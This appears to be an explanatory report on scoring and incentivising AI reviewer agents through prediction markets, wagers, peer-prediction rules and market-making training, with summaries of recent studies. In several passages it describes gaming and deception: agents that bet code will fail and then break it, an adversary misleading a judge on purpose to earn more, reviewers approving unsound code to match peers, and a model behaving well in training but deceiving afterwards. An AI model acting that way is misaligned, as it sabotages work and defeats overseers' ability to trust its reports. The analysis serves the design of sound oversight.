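A prediction market needs a question that will be settled, and traders predict whatever event determines the payout. If hidden tests settle the bets, a reviewer that finds a security hole the tests don't cover still has an incentive to bet that the code will pass. The operator could instead settle the bets on whether engineers confirm a serious fault within 90 days, but would then have to wait 90 days to pay anyone.

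If the operator discards code without testing it because the price is low, the question is never settled, and reviewers who correctly predicted failure don't get paid. One remedy is to audit a random 5% of all submissions, including those the operator would otherwise discard, and cancel the bets on the rest. The reviewer in the worked trade would then expect a profit of about 1 instead of 19.3, but would still do best by moving the price to 0.8. The operator could restore the incentive by making b twenty times larger. Agents that can edit the code shouldn't trade, because they could bet that it will fail and then break it.

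A prediction market's price can't reflect information that no trader has, so it helps if traders have different information. If ten copies of a model misread a specification in the same way, the first copy moves the price to their shared estimate and the other nine have no reason to trade. The lack of trading might then look like evidence that the price is right.

**Agents that respond to the payoff.** As with debaters and red teams, describing the payoff in a prompt may not be enough to change how agents trade, so developers may have to train them on their profits. Developers can also let agents keep their winnings, which gives those with a good record more influence on later prices, even if none of them trades to make a profit.

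### Paying reviewers when nobody can check the answer

Some judgements, such as whether a program's design will be easy to maintain, may never have a definite outcome. An operator can then reward reviewers based on how their answers compare with each other's. Rewarding them for matching the majority would directly encourage conformity, so researchers have looked for better comparisons.

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The main part of the score is

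ln(actual share giving the answer / geometric mean of the predicted shares).

If everyone predicted that 15% of reviewers would call a design faulty and 30% do, each reviewer in that 30% scores ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.69. The other 70% each score ln(0.70/0.85), or −0.19. Reviewers also earn points for accurate predictions.

The method works because people's opinions are evidence about what others think. A reviewer that has noticed a fault has reason to expect that others noticed it too, so it should expect "faulty" to be a more common answer than the group as a whole predicts. Answering honestly is then its best strategy, even if it expects to be in the minority, provided it believes the others are answering honestly and predicting well.

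But the score is calculated without checking the design. If 30% of the reviewers had called a sound design faulty because they shared the same misreading, they would have earned the same 0.69. When the reviewers are copies of one model, a surprisingly common answer may just be a mistake they share. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) combines models' answers using the relationships between those answers. Its main theory assumes that models are independent once the question and its right answer are fixed, though the paper also extends the theory beyond that case.

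*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that scores forecasts against a later forecast instead of the outcome. Agents report in turn, and the market may end at random after each report. It then pays all but a few agents based on how close their predictions were to the final one. The final prediction can stand in for the truth because agents that report later can draw on more information.

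This reasoning requires the later agents to report what they know. Suppose a reviewer gives the code a 30% chance of being sound but expects later reviewers to approve almost anything and leave the final price at 0.9. If the market scores the reviewer's trade against that final price instead of the actual outcome, the reviewer loses 42.6 on average by moving the price from 0.5 to their honest estimate of 0.3, but gains 36.8 by moving it to 0.9. If every reviewer expects the others to approve, each does best by approving, whether or not the code is sound. Paying reviewers by comparing them with their peers can therefore bring back the agreement for its own sake that the market was meant to prevent.

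*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, classifies this design as payment by comparison with peers rather than a true market. It describes an ordinary market settled on its own final price as a bubble, because the shares have no value apart from what traders think others will pay. Researchers once settled a market on scientific replications this way because the replications were taking too long. Its prices turned out to predict about 75% of the outcomes correctly, but the traders had expected the real results to decide their payments, so the episode doesn't show that a market can work without an outcome.

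Researchers can also train and evaluate language models by comparing their answers with those of other models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores a model by how much its answer helps another model predict other models' answers, and reports that the method resists deception. As with the truth serum, an answer can help predict the others because the models share an error.

Another option is to let a judge settle the question. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes using a language model to accept or reject each piece of evidence that traders submit. Traders then have a limited time to stake money to bid for the right to challenge the ruling, and the winner must write a counter-argument. The stake discourages frivolous challenges, but the method still depends on the judge's ability to recognize a good argument.

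### Market making

Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal, *AI safety via market making*, trains two models, a predictor and an adversary. The predictor forecasts what a judge will think of a question at the end of the process. The adversary then looks for an argument that will move the judge's opinion as far as possible from that forecast. They repeat this until no new argument makes much difference. If training succeeds, the predictor's first forecast already accounts for every argument the adversary could make.

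For example, suppose a judge gives a program a 20% chance of being faulty, and the predictor forecasts 20%. The adversary shows an input that crashes the program, and the judge's estimate rises to 90%. With training, the predictor learns to forecast 90% from the start. The adversary can now gain by arguing the other way, perhaps by showing that the specification rules out that input. Unlike a debater, the adversary has no answer of its own to defend. It argues in whichever direction would correct the forecast, and gains nothing once the forecast is right.

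The main objection to market making is that it rewards the predictor for forecasting the judge's final opinion even when that opinion is wrong, which can happen if the judge believes a false argument and can't follow the rebuttal. Like judged debate, market making therefore needs a judge who is closer to the truth after hearing the arguments.

The adversary might also mislead the judge on purpose and correct the error later. Moving the judge from 50% to 20% and then to 90% adds up to 100 points of movement, compared with 40 for going straight to 90%. To prevent this, the adversary must care only about its current argument, and training may not produce such an agent. Traders in an ordinary market can use the same trick if others copy their early trades.

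Supporters argue that a judge could use the predictor's answers to easier questions to check its answers to harder ones. In the earlier example of a false sum, the predictor might give 40 as the total of eight numbers. The adversary could show the judge that the same predictor gives 17 and 22 for the two halves, which add up to 39. But this exposes the error only if the predictor already answers the smaller questions correctly and the judge can rely on those answers.

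Training could also produce a model that behaves well during training and deceives people afterwards. Hubinger accepts this risk and suggests having an overseer inspect the model's internal workings during training. He argues that market making is a good training objective, but doesn't claim that training is guaranteed to achieve it.

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu et al., 2025) tested a simplified version on 16 models and five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. One copy of a model gave an answer with a probability, and another copy argued against it for up to ten rounds. Depending on the model family, average accuracy fell by up to 1.0 percentage point or rose by up to 10.0. Qwen 8B gained 11 to 18 points on every set, while both gpt-oss models became less accurate on four of the five.

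Gho and colleagues used prompts instead of training, and had no separate judge whose opinion the model could predict. They measured improvement over the model's first answer but, unlike Hao and colleagues, did not test whether the model would have improved by reconsidering without an adversary. Some of the gains may therefore not be due to the adversary.

### Markets on scientific replication

The best-known test of markets as reviewers used human traders. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) set up markets where traders bet on whether replications of 44 psychology studies would succeed. According to *Prediction markets can help identify research results* (2015), the markets were about 70% accurate. More relevant here, they also did better than a survey of the same traders' individual forecasts.

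Later projects make it less clear that markets add much to a survey. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, combined data on 103 findings from four projects in the social and behavioural sciences because each project was too small to be conclusive alone. *Replication Markets in the Social and Behavioural Sciences*, which covers the same findings, reports that both the market forecasts and the average survey answers correlated with the replication results. An operator might therefore get much of the benefit of a market by asking reviewers for separate probabilities and averaging them.

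These projects were unusually well suited to prediction markets because a new experiment settled each question and the traders were researchers with their own knowledge of the field. Neither condition is guaranteed when several copies of a model review code.

### Markets among language models

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) finds that a plain average of language models' forecasts has about twice the Brier score (a measure of squared error, so lower is better) of a human prediction market, even when both use information up to the same date. An earlier study found that models matched a human crowd, but that crowd was made up of volunteers who each forecast at a single point in time. In a market, informed traders can bet repeatedly and react to one another. The comparison with the market can't show whether trading would help models, because the human traders may simply know more.

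In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of Llama 3.1 8B trade under Hanson's rule, with b = 100. Each question offered a true answer and a false one, such as a common misconception. A single agent was right 70.2% of the time. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents were right 67.6%, 68.0%, 66.0% and 69.6% of the time, and none was clearly different from the single agent.

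The reason was that the copies made the same mistakes. If N agents' errors have an average correlation ρ, they are worth roughly

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. At the measured correlation of 0.70, both ten agents and a thousand are worth about 1.4. Training on human or model preferences seems to increase the correlation. In one family of 8-billion-parameter models, it rose from 0.56 before preference training to 0.80 afterwards. The correlation between models from different families was about 0.40, compared with 0.68 between copies. Giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, also reduced it, from 0.60 to 0.44, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

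Begin and colleagues compared the market with peer discussion, not with a majority vote. Discussion was more accurate when nine of the ten agents were honest (74.0% compared with 67.6%). When nine of the ten deliberately backed the wrong answer, the market was more accurate (59.6% compared with 44.0%), possibly because agents can't make misleading arguments through bets.

The agents also didn't choose how much to bet. A program set each bet from the agent's stated confidence, which was usually between 0.9 and 1 whether or not the agent was right. In another test, the market became much more accurate when dishonest agents didn't bet against the truth if the price already strongly favored it. Begin and colleagues call this self-deterrence, but their program made the agents skip those bets. The experiment therefore shows little about how models respond to profit.

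In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), three models predicted whether six others would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. When they bet play money, choosing their own stakes, they were right 81.5% of the time, compared with 79.1% without betting, a difference that could be chance. The size of their bets did indicate confidence, since 168 of the 170 largest were right, compared with 74% of the smallest. But the models answered only yes or no when they weren't betting, so asking them for a probability might have revealed their confidence just as well.

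Even with stakes, the models didn't fully use an obvious pattern. Four of the six models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, while the other two answered 22% and 38% correctly. Always predicting success for the four strong models and failure for the two weak ones would have been right 86.2% of the time.

### Wagers compared with a plain average

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, make the comparison with a plain average that the trading experiments lack. Their agents don't trade. Each gives one set of probabilities and one wager, and the system averages the probabilities using the wagers as weights. An agent's payment is

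w × (s − r − c × w),

where w is its wager, s its score under a strictly proper rule, r a benchmark based on the other agents' forecasts, and c a constant that makes large wagers expensive. The best wager is the expected lead over the benchmark, s − r, divided by 2c. An agent that expects no lead should wager nothing, which leaves it out of the average.

For each model, Luo and colleagues trained a small network to choose the wager from the model's internal activity. They left the models' predictions unchanged. The table shows accuracy on their first version of the benchmark.

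| Agents and questions | Plain average | Best single agent | Weighted by wagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies, one given a relevant research abstract | 71.7% | 87.6% | 87.0% |
| Eight copies, one given a relevant research abstract | 67.2% | 87.6% | 87.1% |
| Four different models, medical exam questions | 76.5% | 79.8% | 81.2% |
| Four different models, academic questions (MMLU) | 85.2% | 87.2% | 86.8% |
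| Four different models, school science questions | 87.4% | 90.4% | 89.9% |

In the first two rows, the best single agent is the copy with the abstract. The wagers let that copy outweigh the copies without it, whereas the plain average diluted its answer. When the agents were different models with no private information, wagers still beat the average but beat the best single model only on the medical questions.

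Wagers can also identify an informed agent that sounds less certain than the rest. Luo and colleagues built a forecasting test in which the relevant evidence often made the outcome look more uncertain. When one of four copies of an agent had the evidence, the plain average of their forecasts missed the correct probabilities by a mean of 33.0 percentage points. Weighting the forecasts by confidence increased the error to 44.0 points because it favoured the uninformed copies, while wagers reduced it to 8.7. A reviewer that has found a reason for doubt is in the same position as the informed copy.

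These results support rewarding agents that have better information, but they don't show that a traded price beats an average. Training the wagers also required questions with known answers. An operator with such questions could instead train a central program to weight the agents, and the central method that Luo and colleagues tested did about as well or slightly better. With wagers, though, separate companies could take part without revealing their models' internal workings, and they would have no reason to exaggerate their confidence.

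### Recording a forecast before the argument

A reviewer can benefit from stating a probability even if nobody bets on it. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) had agents list their main claims, the evidence for each and their confidence before reading a user's complaint. Despite the method's name, the agents had no stake and received no payoff.

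In one set of code reviews, five Gemini models abandoned correct work after a mistaken complaint in 8.9% to 28.4% of cases. When they could consult the record written before the complaint, none did so in more than 0.3%. Writing the same record after reading the complaint gave very little of this benefit. Telling agents to be stubborn also reduced mistaken reversals, but only by making them reject valid corrections. In a test with 20 professional reports, the record raised the share that passed after review from 30% to 95% for the weakest model. For the strongest model, it lowered the share from 95% to 90%, a difference of one report.

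An operator could use the same record to measure reviewer drift. The reviewer would state the probability that the code will pass the hidden tests, both before and after the author agent's reply, and the operator would score both forecasts after the tests ran. If the reviewer moved from 0.2 to 0.9, its score under the logarithmic rule with b = 100 would rise by 150.4 if the code passed and fall by 207.9 if it failed. Such a change would improve its average score only if the code passed more than 58% of the time. Over many reviews, a lower average score after the replies than before them would show that the replies were making the forecasts worse, even if the reviewer never changed a verdict.
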